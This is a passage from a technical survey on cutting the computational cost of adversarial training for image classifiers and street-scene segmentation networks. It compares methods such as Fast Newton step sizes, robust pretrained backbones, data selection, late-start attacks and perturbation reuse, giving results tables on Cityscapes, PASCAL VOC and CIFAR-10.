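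Teymourian and colleagues use gradients from training as an early warning that FGSM and PGD accuracy may diverge. They compare the pixel gradient used for the attack with the pixel gradient from the weight update that follows. Training already computes the first, and the second only requires continuing the update's backward pass through the first layer. In one CIFAR-10 run, the similarity between the two gradients began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

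Their training method, SORA, uses a related measure, *v*, to set the next step size:

$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}$$

Here α₀ is a base step size, and *v* is a running average that equals 1 when the gradient is the same before and after the attack step. A *v* of 0.5 doubles the base step and 0.9 multiplies it by ten, up to a fixed maximum. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between zero and α*, so the network trains on changes of many sizes. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented the collapse with the same settings on different datasets and networks.

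Pan's remedy reverses the collapse after it begins. When accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images drops by more than a set amount, the program replaces the weights with their running average. This is not enough for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too. Pan therefore added loss terms that keep the network's outputs on original and altered images close together. With the loss terms alone, half of the CIFAR-10 runs still collapsed, but none did when the reset was also used.

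These runs reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing classifiers. The extra loss terms require both the original and the altered image, so training takes about three passes per image, the same as PGD-2. On CIFAR-100, Pan's method scored 0.25 points higher than a multi-step baseline with roughly half the computation.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a smaller overhead. Its method only adds gradient-size calculations to FGSM and takes 1.02 times as long to train. With a noisy start and a consistency term, it reached 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. All four papers concern classifiers.

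### Choosing one step size for half a million pixels

Wiens and Hammer designed their method for segmentation. They wanted a step just long enough to change the network's prediction, so that training would not skip over mistakes closer to the original image. An earlier method for classifiers searched for this length by testing several step sizes, which requires extra forward passes. Wiens and Hammer estimate it from a single gradient.

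The estimate starts with the margin of one prediction, *g*. Suppose the attack moves every input value by *s* in the direction that lowers the margin. If the margin changes linearly, each value lowers it by *s* times the size of its own gradient. The sum of these sizes over all the values is the L1 norm of the gradient, written ‖∇*g*‖₁, so the new margin is

$$g(x_{\text{adv}}) \approx g(x) - s\,\|\nabla_x g(x)\|_1$$

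The prediction changes where the margin reaches zero, which gives

$$s = \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla_x g(x)\|_1}$$

This is one step of Newton's method for finding where a function crosses zero, and Wiens and Hammer call their approach the Fast Newton Method.

A segmentation network has a separate margin for every pixel. Calculating a step for each would take about 507,000 gradients for a 712×712 crop. Wiens and Hammer instead average the margins over all the labelled pixels and take the gradient of that average, which needs only one backward computation:

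$$s = \frac{\bar g(x)}{\|\nabla_x \bar g(x)\|_1}$$

If the mean margin is 2 and the L1 norm of its gradient is 100, the step is 2/100 = 0.02, or about 5/255. If training later makes the network less sensitive and the norm falls to 50 with the same margin, the step doubles to 0.04. The method has no settings to tune and no fixed perturbation limit, so the training examples can become stronger as the network does.

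Averaging the margins also has the advantage of giving every pixel equal weight. In the two-pixel example that explained SegPGD, the pixel that was already wrong dominated the gradient and sent PGD in the wrong direction. An attack on the average margin moves in the useful direction, because raising the input lowers the margin by 1 at the correct pixel and raises it by only 0.5 at the wrong one.

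Using the average margin can also make the attack fail. If half the pixels have a margin of +2 and the other half −2, the mean is zero and the attack leaves the image unchanged, even though half the predictions are still correct. If the mean is negative, as it could be early in training, the formula gives a negative step and makes the image easier to classify. Averaging over only the correct pixels could avoid this, but Wiens and Hammer did not test that version.

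### The robustness curves on Cityscapes

Wiens and Hammer trained five versions of PSPNet on Cityscapes. One used no attack, and the others used FGSM with a fixed step of 0.03, FGSM with a random step between 0 and 0.03, the Fast Newton Method, or three-step BIM. They measured mIoU while increasing the perturbation limit from 0 to 0.04. They published the results as curves, so readers can rank the models but can't get exact scores.

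Under an FGSM attack, both FGSM-trained networks did better than the BIM-trained network, and the Fast Newton network did slightly worse than it. Under a ten-step BIM attack, the network trained with a fixed FGSM step lost performance almost as fast as the one without adversarial training. The one trained with a random step was much more robust, and the Fast Newton network was more robust still. It outperformed three-step BIM training at small perturbation limits and matched it at larger ones.

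The Fast Newton Method takes a single attack step, as FGSM does, and added about a quarter as much training time as three-step BIM.

The good result for random steps agrees with work on classifiers. De Jorge and colleagues tried a similar variation, multiplying each value of the perturbation by a random number between 0 and 1, and it prevented the collapse at every limit they tested. However, it gave less robustness than N-FGSM, reaching 39.37% on a wide CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8/255, compared with 49.53% for N-FGSM. Wiens and Hammer did not have N-FGSM to compare with, since both papers appeared in 2022.

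### Does single-step training work for segmentation?

Gu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in the same year, writing that single-step adversarial training does not work well for segmentation because one step is too weak to fool the network. On Cityscapes, FGSM lowered the mIoU of an ordinary PSPNet from 73.98 to 43.76, or to 38.53 when the step used only correctly classified pixels. PGD-10 lowered it to 0.96.

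Wong and colleagues concluded from experiments on classifiers that training can succeed with a much weaker attack than testing requires. Gu and colleagues report no scores for a segmentation network trained with a single-step attack, so their results don't test this claim directly.

Indirect evidence suggests that the success of N-FGSM on classifiers may not carry over to segmentation. Going from two attack steps to ten raised the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 classifier by less than two points at 8/255. In Gu and colleagues' Cityscapes experiments, going from three steps to seven added almost 19 points of mIoU under PGD-100. Segmentation therefore seems to depend much more on the number of attack steps used in training.

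Wiens and Hammer's curves leave open whether one attack step can replace many, because the test attack used only ten steps. At a limit of 0.04 and a step size of 0.004, the attack needs all ten steps to reach the limit, so it has none left to correct a step in the wrong direction. Single-step training matched three-step BIM training under this attack, but both networks could still fail under a longer one, because similar networks trained with three-step PGD on half-adversarial batches lost nearly all their mIoU under longer or stronger attacks.

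The ten-step test still revealed the weakness of the network trained with a fixed FGSM step, so choosing a better step size fixed the most obvious failure. It remains unclear whether it produced lasting robustness. Current evidence does not justify relying on single-step training for Cityscapes unless the network has passed a much stronger test.

Single-step training would be more promising if it attacked every image. It would then take two passes per image, fewer than the 2.5 needed for three-step PGD on half the images. In the Cityscapes tests by Halmosi and colleagues, only fully adversarial batches gave real robustness, but those networks were trained with three attack steps.

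Training one PSPNet with N-FGSM and another with the Fast Newton Method, both on fully adversarial batches, would show whether one step is enough. N-FGSM's noise might need to be weaker than for classifiers, since changes of up to 16/255 could hide distant objects that cover only a few pixels. A quick PAdam-Cos test on 50 images would reveal a complete failure.

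## Does starting from a robust pretrained backbone cut the cost?

Researchers usually build a segmentation network on a backbone taken from an ImageNet classifier. Changes of 1/255 per pixel value are enough to fool an ordinary classifier, so adversarial training has to make the backbone robust while also teaching the network to label pixels. Croce and colleagues started from a backbone that was already robust and, on PASCAL VOC, reached the same robustness with a sixth of the computation. They did not test this on driving data, and someone first has to train the robust backbone.

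### How PIR-AT works

Croce and colleagues call their method PIR-AT, for "pre-trained ImageNet robust" adversarial training. It has three steps:

1. Load the backbone of an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier.
2. Attach a segmentation head with random starting weights.
3. Train the whole network on PGD examples, attacking every image.

PIR-AT changes only where the backbone's initial weights come from, so an epoch takes as many passes as before. It saves computation only if the network needs fewer epochs or fewer attack steps.

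Starting from a robust pretrained backbone plausibly reduces the computation needed for adversarial training, because it gives the new head steadier features from the start. A backbone from an ordinary classifier relies partly on fine patterns that a small perturbation can erase or imitate. Adversarial training has to replace those features, so the head has to learn from features that keep changing.

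Experiments on classifiers support part of this explanation. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) took ordinary and robust ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and retrained their last layers on six smaller datasets. With 3,200 training images, close to the 2,975 in Cityscapes, the robust networks were already ahead of the ordinary ones after 11 epochs. They also relied more on shapes and less on textures. On ImageNet pictures with altered textures, the robust network classified 20.1% correctly and the ordinary one 11.4%.

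Utrera and colleagues retrained the networks without any attack and measured accuracy on unaltered images. Their results therefore show that robust features are useful for new tasks, but not that the robustness carries over.

### The savings on PASCAL VOC

The main comparison uses UPerNet, a segmentation network whose head combines features from several stages of the backbone. The backbone is ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that needs about as much computation as ResNet-50. Croce and colleagues trained with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and tested with their SEA attacks.

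The table gives computation in pass-epochs. One pass-epoch is one pass for every training image, so the total is the number of epochs multiplied by K+1. The last three columns give mIoU in per cent.

| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Pass-epochs | Unaltered | SEA at 4/255 | SEA at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
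| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs, adversarial training worked only with the robust backbone. The network with the ordinary backbone scored about as well on unaltered images as one trained without attacks, and was almost as easy to fool. It needed six times as many epochs to come close to the network with the robust backbone. The ratio was the same with five attack steps, where 300 pass-epochs from a robust backbone matched 1,800 from an ordinary one.

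The sixfold saving assumes that both networks train with the same number of attack steps. A team with an ordinary backbone could instead use five steps for 50 epochs and reach 59.0 with 300 pass-epochs. Compared with that option, two-step PIR-AT halves the computation but scores 7 points lower at 8/255. The full sixfold saving applies when a team wants a score near 65 at 4/255, because only the 1,800 pass-epoch run reached that level from an ordinary backbone.

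Croce and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so a gap of about one point, such as 59.6 against 60.8, could be chance, but the gap between 0.1 and 60.8 is too large to be chance.

Halmosi and colleagues largely confirmed the robustness of these networks in an independent test, running their ten attacks on two five-step PIR-AT networks at 8/255. Under attack, the version with ConvNeXt-S, a larger backbone, classified 70.57% of pixels correctly, compared with 71.0% in the original SEA test. Its mIoU was 32.66 instead of 36.4, but the two teams prepared the test images differently. The two PIR-AT networks had the highest pixel accuracy under attack of all the networks tested, although they missed many small objects.

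### A fourfold saving on ADE20K

ADE20K is harder, with 150 classes and a background class. Croce and colleagues trained two networks on it: UPerNet and Segmenter, a smaller network with a transformer backbone. All the runs in this table used five attack steps.

| Network | Starting backbone | Epochs | Pass-epochs | mIoU, unaltered | mIoU, SEA at 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UPerNet | Ordinary | 128 | 768 | 26.1 | 12.8 |
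| UPerNet | Robust | 32 | 192 | 25.2 | 13.7 |
| UPerNet | Robust | 128 | 768 | 31.7 | 17.2 |
| Segmenter | Ordinary | 128 | 768 | 26.8 | 11.1 |
| Segmenter | Robust | 32 | 192 | 26.0 | 14.2 |
| Segmenter | Robust | 128 | 768 | 28.7 | 14.9 |

For both networks, 32 epochs from a robust backbone gave more robustness than 128 from an ordinary one. Performance on clean images was about a point lower in the short runs, and UPerNet gained 6.5 points on these images when training continued to 128 epochs. Stopping early to save computation may therefore lose more performance on clean images than on attacked ones. Even after the longer run, UPerNet stayed well below the 41.1 it reached without adversarial training, according to Croce and colleagues' supplement, *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation*.

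### Who pays for the robust backbone?

The pass-epochs above don't include the adversarial training on ImageNet. The ImageNet training set has about 64 billion pixels at 224×224. The PASCAL VOC training set in these experiments had 8,498 images, which Croce and colleagues cropped to 473×473, for a total of 1.9 billion pixels. A two-step, 50-epoch run on ImageNet therefore processes about 34 times as many pixels as the same run on PASCAL VOC.

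Counting pixels multiplied by passes, the 50-epoch ImageNet run comes to about 9,600 billion pixels. On PASCAL VOC, starting from a robust backbone cuts five-step training from about 3,400 billion to 570 billion, which saves about 2,850 billion. By this count, a team that reused the backbone would recover the pretraining computation in its fourth project. But the ConvNeXt-T backbone in the PASCAL VOC table had 300 epochs of two-step training on ImageNet, so recovering that computation would take about 21 projects.

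Pixel counts overstate the relative computation of the ImageNet run, though, because UPerNet does much more arithmetic per pixel than a classifier. Based on the standard layer sizes, the largest layer in its head takes about 590,000 multiplications per image pixel, while the whole ConvNeXt-T backbone takes about 90,000. With the rest of the head included, UPerNet takes roughly ten times as much arithmetic per pixel as the classifier. On that basis, the 50-epoch ImageNet run would take only three to four times as much computation as the shortest PASCAL VOC run, and the savings from one five-step project could offset it. Offsetting the 300-epoch run would take about two projects.

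The tenfold estimate applies only to UPerNet. PSPNet has a much lighter head, so the pixel count gives a more accurate estimate for it.

Croce and colleagues reused robust backbones that were already public, most of them from their own earlier work, so they needed no new ImageNet run. RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, offers others. A team that needs a backbone design nobody has trained robustly would have to do the ImageNet run itself, but could reuse the result in several segmentation networks or object detectors.

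A shorter ImageNet run may be enough. A UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-S backbone, which had only 50 epochs of two-step training on ImageNet, reached 66.0 at 4/255 on PASCAL VOC, compared with 64.9 for ConvNeXt-T with 300 epochs. Croce and colleagues conclude that backbones trained with little compute work well. However, ConvNeXt-S is also the larger network, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shorter pretraining. ConvNeXt-S led by 2.6 points when both models started from ordinary backbones and had the same training, but by only 1.1 with robust backbones, so the shorter pretraining may have lost a point or two.

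### Can the backbone stay frozen?

If the backbone is already robust, a team might hope to freeze it and train only the head on unaltered images, so that segmentation training would need no adversarial examples.

Two studies suggest that using a robust backbone without adversarially training the segmentation network gives up much of the robustness. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) compared networks on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. A robust ResNet-50 backbone improved the scores under attack, but adversarially training the segmentation network raised pixel accuracy further. The test used the same three-step PGD attack as the adversarial training, so the scores probably overstate the robustness of all the networks.

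The other study, *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024), used Cityscapes. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues started from DINO, a transformer backbone that learns from images without labels. They made it more robust with DeACL, which trains a copy of the backbone to match the original's features on unaltered images and to keep its features for attacked images close to its own features for the unaltered versions. They then froze the backbone and trained a single linear layer to label the pixels.

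| Backbone on Cityscapes | mIoU, unaltered | mIoU, attack on the features | mIoU, SegPGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO | 45 | 6 | 6 |
| DINO with DeACL | 36 | 31 | 3 |

DeACL protected the network well against an attack that pushes the features as far as possible from their original values, but gave no protection against SegPGD, which uses the labels. Both attacks used 20 steps and a limit of 8/255. SegPGD probably still succeeded because small changes to the features can flip the predicted labels if they point in the directions to which the linear layer is most sensitive. About 10 epochs of DeACL noticeably improved resistance to the feature attack, but further training hardly changed the results under SegPGD.

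This result does not rule out freezing one of the backbones that Croce and colleagues used. Those classifiers kept between 35.0% and 52.4% accuracy on ImageNet under attack at 4/255. The DeACL backbone kept only 2% on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, so it had little task-level robustness to pass on. The DeACL experiment also trained only one linear layer, on unaltered images, whereas PIR-AT trains the whole network on attacked images.

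Claims that large pretrained backbones are "robust" need checking for the same reason. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found that DINOv2, the successor to DINO, handled blur, JPEG compression and greyscale conversion well but collapsed under plain PGD. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports much better segmentation on ADE20K after adding learned inputs to DINOv2. However, it left those inputs out of its attacks, assuming they would stay secret, so the result is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows the whole network.

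### Training only part of the weights

A team can attack every image but update only a small share of the weights, instead of freezing the entire backbone. This saves memory but very little computation, because every attack step still has to backpropagate through the whole network to the pixels, even where the weights are frozen.

An efficient attack step already skips the weight gradients. Updating fewer weights can therefore save only the weight gradients in the final training pass, about a third of that pass. As a share of all the computation, the largest possible saving is

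$$\frac{1/3}{1+\tfrac{2}{3}K} = \frac{1}{3+2K}$$

The saving is 14% with two attack steps and 8% with five. Freezing all the early layers can roughly double it, because the final backward pass can stop before reaching them.

The best-known way to train fewer weights is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It keeps a weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to *W*. For a 768×768 matrix and a rank of 32, *B* and *A* together have about 49,000 weights, compared with 590,000 in *W*. In *FullLoRA*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted this to adversarial training by normalising the features before they enter the added matrices. On CIFAR-10, they trained about 5% of the weights and came within one or two percentage points of the robust accuracy from training them all. They also claim a shorter training time.

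Timings from October 2026 suggest the opposite, at least for ordinary LoRA. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) compares LoRA with full training and with a new method, SAFT. SAFT runs one epoch of adversarial training, adds up the size of each weight's gradient, and then updates only the weights with the largest totals. The network in the table is a transformer with 85 million weights that started from an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack.

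| Training | Weights updated | Seconds per update | Peak memory (GiB) | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All weights | 85.2 million | 1.118 | 6.55 | 41.16 | 14.92 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 1.629 | 6.13 | 38.63 | 4.89 |
| SAFT | 3.1 million | 1.114 | 5.58 | 41.61 | 14.34 |

LoRA took 46% longer per update than full training, probably because every attack step must also pass through the added matrices. It also lost most of its robustness on TinyImageNet, a dataset of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. SAFT nearly matched full training on both datasets, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.04% to 82.55%.

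Wang and colleagues state that SAFT does not save time or computation, since their code still computes every gradient. Their 40-epoch estimate also leaves out the extra epoch for choosing the weights, which would add about 2.5%.

SAFT saves about 1 GiB of memory by storing fewer gradients and less optimizer data, so the saving depends on the number of weights, not image size. It was 15% of the total for 32×32 images. On Cityscapes, the stored layer outputs take up far more memory, so the same saving would be a smaller share of the total. Wang and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it is unknown whether updating 5% of the weights would be enough to make a segmentation network robust.

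### Carrying PIR-AT over to street scenes

Even *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, which attacks other networks on Cityscapes, relies on the published PASCAL VOC scores to discuss PIR-AT. Halmosi and colleagues trained their fully adversarial Cityscapes networks from ordinary ImageNet backbones, and the networks' mIoU on unaltered images fell by half.

On PASCAL VOC, the fully adversarial PSPNet of Halmosi and colleagues scored only 24.31 on unaltered images, while a PSPNet trained with PIR-AT, which starts from a robust backbone, scored 68.9. But UPerNet scored 73.1 with an ordinary backbone and only 2.1 points more with a robust one. The gap between the two PSPNets may therefore be due more to the smaller perturbation limit that Croce and colleagues used, and to other training settings, than to the starting weights.

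Most adversarial training on Cityscapes has used PSPNet with ResNet-50. On ImageNet, the robust ResNet-50 kept 35.0% accuracy under attack, against 49.5% for ConvNeXt-T. On PASCAL VOC, PSPNet scored 47.7 at 4/255 after PIR-AT, while UPerNet reached 59.0 starting from an ordinary ConvNeXt-T, with the same 300 pass-epochs. The heads and training settings also differed, but keeping ResNet-50 only because earlier papers used it may lose more robustness than a robust start recovers.

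The 50 epochs do not carry over directly either. On PASCAL VOC, they process about 425,000 training images, counting repeats, which is equivalent to 143 epochs on Cityscapes or 61 on the BDD100K segmentation set. Training for 50 epochs on Cityscapes would therefore give the network about a third as much training.

The most informative first experiment would be to train the same network twice on Cityscapes, once from an ordinary backbone and once from a robust one, with two attack steps on every image and a perturbation limit of 4/255. At 143 epochs, each run would take about 1.3 million passes, nearly three times as many as one SEA test. On PASCAL VOC, the difference between the two backbones was clearest with these attack settings. If the difference on street scenes is anywhere near as large, a PAdam-Cos test on 50 images would be enough to detect it.

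## Can a team attack fewer or smaller images, or reuse old perturbations?

The computation an attack takes depends on how many pixels it covers and how often it runs. A team can reduce it by shrinking or cropping the images, skipping the attack for some images or epochs, or starting each attack from an earlier perturbation. Researchers already train on crops of Cityscapes images. The experiments on the other methods used image classifiers, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to street scenes.

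### Smaller images and crops

Halmosi and colleagues halved the width and height of the Cityscapes images and trained on random 449×449 crops. Each crop has 10.4 times fewer pixels than a full frame, a factor of 4 from resizing and 2.6 from cropping. The table compares one epoch of PGD-3 on different inputs, with full passes counted and every image attacked.

| Training input | Pixels per image (million) | Share of the scene visible | Billion pixels per epoch with PGD-3 |
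| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full frame, 2048×1024 | 2.10 | 100% | 25 |
| 712×712 crop at full size | 0.51 | 24% | 6.0 |
| Half-size frame, 1024×512 | 0.52 | 100% | 6.2 |
| 449×449 crop at half size | 0.20 | 38% | 2.4 |

An epoch of PGD-3 on the smallest crops processes less than half as many pixels as an ordinary epoch on full frames. But each epoch covers only 38% of each scene, so the network may need more epochs. Halmosi and colleagues used 400 epochs, which covered each scene about 154 times.

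Robustness learned on crops seems to carry over to larger images at the same scale. When Halmosi and colleagues attacked whole half-size frames, their fully adversarial SegPGD network still labelled about 70% of the pixels correctly. They did not train a network on whole frames for comparison.

Halving an image's height and width is riskier for small objects. A pedestrian 40 pixels tall and 16 wide covers 640 pixels in the original image but 160 at half size. PSPNet's backbone normally produces one set of features for each 8×8 block of pixels, so the pedestrian shrinks from about ten blocks to two or three. The network then has less information about the pedestrian, even without an attack.

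A car could also shrink its camera images and run the network at half size. If it averages each 2×2 block of pixels, an attacker can still change the smaller image by the full perturbation limit by changing all four pixels equally. The attacker can't exceed the limit, because the average of four changes within it is also within it. A robust score measured at half size therefore applies to such a car, but the car also loses detail by shrinking its images.

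If the car runs the network on full frames instead, every object appears twice as large as in the half-size images. Halmosi and colleagues did not test this, and the evidence from classifiers is mixed. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) took networks trained at 224×224 with a limit of 4/255 and tested them at sizes from 192 to 384. Choosing a larger test size improved both clean and robust accuracy.

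A larger image gives the attack more values to change. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) found 32×32 photographs easier to attack after enlarging them to 384×384, with 144 times as many pixels. It tested whether networks could recognise unfamiliar kinds of images, which is a different task from segmentation. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) found that larger inputs helped at small perturbation limits, but that defences lost accuracy faster on them as the limit grew. Those defences cleaned up the images before classification and did not use adversarial training.

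Adversarial training seems to work over a range of image sizes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared several defences on three classification tasks, and adversarial training gave the most robust network in every case except one task at 400 pixels. However, the paper trained and tested each network at one image size, so its results don't show whether a network stays robust when the size changes.

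A team could do most of the training on small images and finish on large ones. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) reports that an ordinary classifier trained this way performed better on 384×384 images than one trained at that size throughout, and took 151.5 hours to train instead of 348.5. On Cityscapes, 360 epochs on frames at half the width and height, followed by 40 on full frames, would take about a third of the computation of 400 full-size epochs. No one has tested whether 40 epochs would be enough to make the network robust at full size.

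Shrinking images can cut training time by less than it cuts the pixel count. In the same 2019 experiments, training at 128×128 instead of 224×224 reduced the pixels by 67% but the hours by only 17%, perhaps because loading the images took much of the time. Adversarial training spends more time on passes through the network, so it should benefit more from smaller images.

### Attacking only some of the images

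If some images help training more than others, a team could attack only those. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attacked a quarter of each batch. They favoured images with a margin close to zero, where the network is least certain, by weighting each image by one over the size of its margin. An image with a margin of 0.5 was therefore eight times as likely to be picked as one with a margin of 4. The network then trained on all the original images plus the altered versions of the selected ones.

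On CIFAR-10, selecting images to attack by margin gave 40.25% accuracy under PGD-40, compared with 38.02% for attacking every image and 30.23% for attacking a random quarter. Ye and colleagues trained with ten attack steps, so based on the number of passes, their method should be about 2.9 times as fast as attacking every image. They describe the measured speedup as nearly twofold, but their times of 198.53 and 255.62 minutes make it only 1.29 times as fast.

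The robustness test may also have been too weak to rank the methods reliably. An ordinary network kept 11.55% accuracy under the same attack, whereas a strong attack at 8/255 normally leaves an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with almost none.

Selecting images by margin would be harder for segmentation, because each pixel has its own margin. The average margin may differ little between images, since most street scenes contain both large margins on the road and small margins along the edges of objects. Selecting pixels instead, as the EroSeg attack of Song and colleagues does, wouldn't save computation, because each step still requires a pass through the whole network.

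Training on the unselected images unaltered is a bigger concern. On Cityscapes, models trained on half-adversarial batches had almost no robustness to strong attacks, so attacking only a quarter of the images is unlikely to do better.

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, train on a selected subset of the images. Every few epochs, their program attacks the whole dataset and calculates the loss gradients for the network's last layer. It then selects a small set of weighted batches whose combined gradient approximates that of the full dataset. Until the next selection, the network trains only on adversarial versions of those batches.

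In one test, adding the unselected images back unaltered raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.67% to 84.31% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.23% to 40.05%. For a team that needs robustness, dropping the unselected images looks like the better choice.

The next table shows their results for a larger CIFAR-10 network. Selection kept half of the images.

| Training | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
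| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All images, full schedule | 2,713 | 86.25 | 45.49 |
| Selected half, full schedule | 1,364 | 83.47 | 42.16 |
| All images, half the epochs | 1,024 | 86.79 | 48.86 |
| Selected half, half the epochs | 523 | 84.28 | 48.98 |

Halving the number of epochs took less time than selecting half the images, and gave higher clean and robust accuracy. A team should therefore check whether its training run is too long before adding a selection method. On the shorter schedule, selection halved the time again without reducing robustness, though clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

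The savings depend on how often the program reselects the images to attack. With PGD-3, attacking all the images takes 4 passes per image in each epoch, and attacking half takes an average of 2. Each selection adds about 3.3 passes per image for the attack and the last-layer gradients. Selecting every ten epochs brings the average to 2.3 passes, but selecting every epoch brings it to 5.3, more than attacking all the images. Dolatabadi and colleagues nevertheless measured a 43% saving with selection in every epoch, so their program may have used a weaker attack to select images than to train.

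Researchers also disagree about which images to keep. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often a network misclassified them during training. Robust accuracy on test images rose when the later epochs left out the hardest images and fell when they included them. Ye and colleagues' method also rarely picks images that the network gets wrong by a wide margin, so the two findings may be compatible. Among street scenes, though, the hard images may be those with distant pedestrians or rare vehicles, which a team can't safely leave out.

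Selecting a subset of images is probably safer on a large dataset. *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* (2024) describes an earlier method that dropped images as training went on and lost both accuracy and robustness. It also cites theoretical work showing that robust networks need more data than ordinary ones. Halving Cityscapes would leave fewer than 1,500 images, compared with 35,000 for the BDD100K detection set.

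### Starting the attacks late

Another option is to train on unaltered images at first and attack every image from some later epoch onwards. If a fraction *d* of the epochs comes before the switch, the average cost per image, relative to ordinary training, is

$$C = 1 + (1-d)K$$

Starting PGD-3 halfway through training takes an average of 2.5 passes per image. Attacking half of each batch throughout takes the same number, but with a late start, the second half of training, which produces the final weights, is fully adversarial.

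In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 from the start, saved its weights along the way and used the old weights to make adversarial examples. Examples made with weights from the early epochs hardly fooled the finished network, so the attacks in those epochs seemed largely wasted.

Starting the attacks late cut training time from 14.7 hours to 7.8. Ordinary training took 2.2 hours, which implies that the switch came after roughly 86 of the 155 epochs. Accuracy under PGD-100 was 47.4%, compared with 46.5% when attacking from the start. On the other networks tested with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a late start saved 36% to 46% of the time, with similar or better robustness.

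The switch has to happen while the network's weights can still change quickly. Training usually lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, one or more times towards the end. When Gupta and colleagues switched after the first reduction, both clean and robust accuracy were lower. Their program therefore switches when the training loss levels off, judged by comparing the latest loss with the average over the preceding epochs.

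*Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) reports similar savings. An adversarial epoch took 90 seconds and an ordinary one 25, so 200 adversarial epochs took 18,000 seconds. Using ordinary training for the first 140 epochs cut the total to 8,900 seconds, 49% of the original time, without a loss in performance. *Reducing Adversarial Training Cost with Gradient Approximation* (2023) combined a late start to adversarial training with approximate gradients that take less computation, and saved about 70% on CIFAR-10.

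Segmentation may benefit less from starting adversarial training late. On PASCAL VOC, Croce and colleagues started from an ordinary backbone, and 50 epochs with two attack steps gave almost no robustness. A late start gives ordinary features even longer to develop, so the network may need more adversarial epochs to replace them. A late start also fits poorly with a robust backbone, because long ordinary training could undo its robustness. A short trial on Cityscapes could compare switching to adversarial training after 100 epochs with switching after 200, keeping the learning rate high until well after each switch.

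### Carrying perturbations from one epoch to the next

Adversarial training normally makes new perturbations in every epoch, but Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found that perturbations from recent epochs remain useful. By two measures, examples made with the weights from any of the previous three epochs were at least 93% as effective on the current network as on the one they were made for. Their method, ATTA, saves each image's perturbation and starts the next epoch's attack from it. The "free" method reuses a perturbation only while it repeats the same batch.

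Small attacks can add up over several epochs this way. On CIFAR-10, one attack step per epoch for ten epochs raised the loss as much as a fresh 12-step attack.

Random crops and flips complicate the reuse, because a perturbation only works at the position where the attack made it. ATTA handles this as follows:

1. Load the original image and its saved altered version, give both the same random crop and flip, and record these changes.
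2. Attack the altered crop for one or more steps, keeping it within the perturbation limit around the original.
3. Update the network's weights on the result.
4. Undo the flip and write the new perturbation back to the place the crop came from.

Suppose a 449-pixel-wide crop starts at column 300 of a half-size Cityscapes frame and the program flips it horizontally. Counting from zero, column 10 of the flipped crop is column 738 of the frame, so the program saves that column's perturbation there. If the next crop of the frame starts at column 500 and isn't flipped, the same perturbation appears in column 238 of that crop.

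With this realignment and one attack step per epoch, the network reached 50.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20. Reusing perturbations without realigning them gave 42.55%, and removing the crops and flips gave 41.64%.

The number after ATTA in the table is the number of attack steps per epoch.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
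| PGD-1 | 435 | 93.18 | 22.30 |
| PGD-10 | 2,027 | 87.49 | 47.07 |
| ATTA-1 | 134 | 85.71 | 50.96 |
| ATTA-3 | 267 | 85.44 | 52.56 |
| ATTA-10 | 690 | 83.80 | 54.33 |

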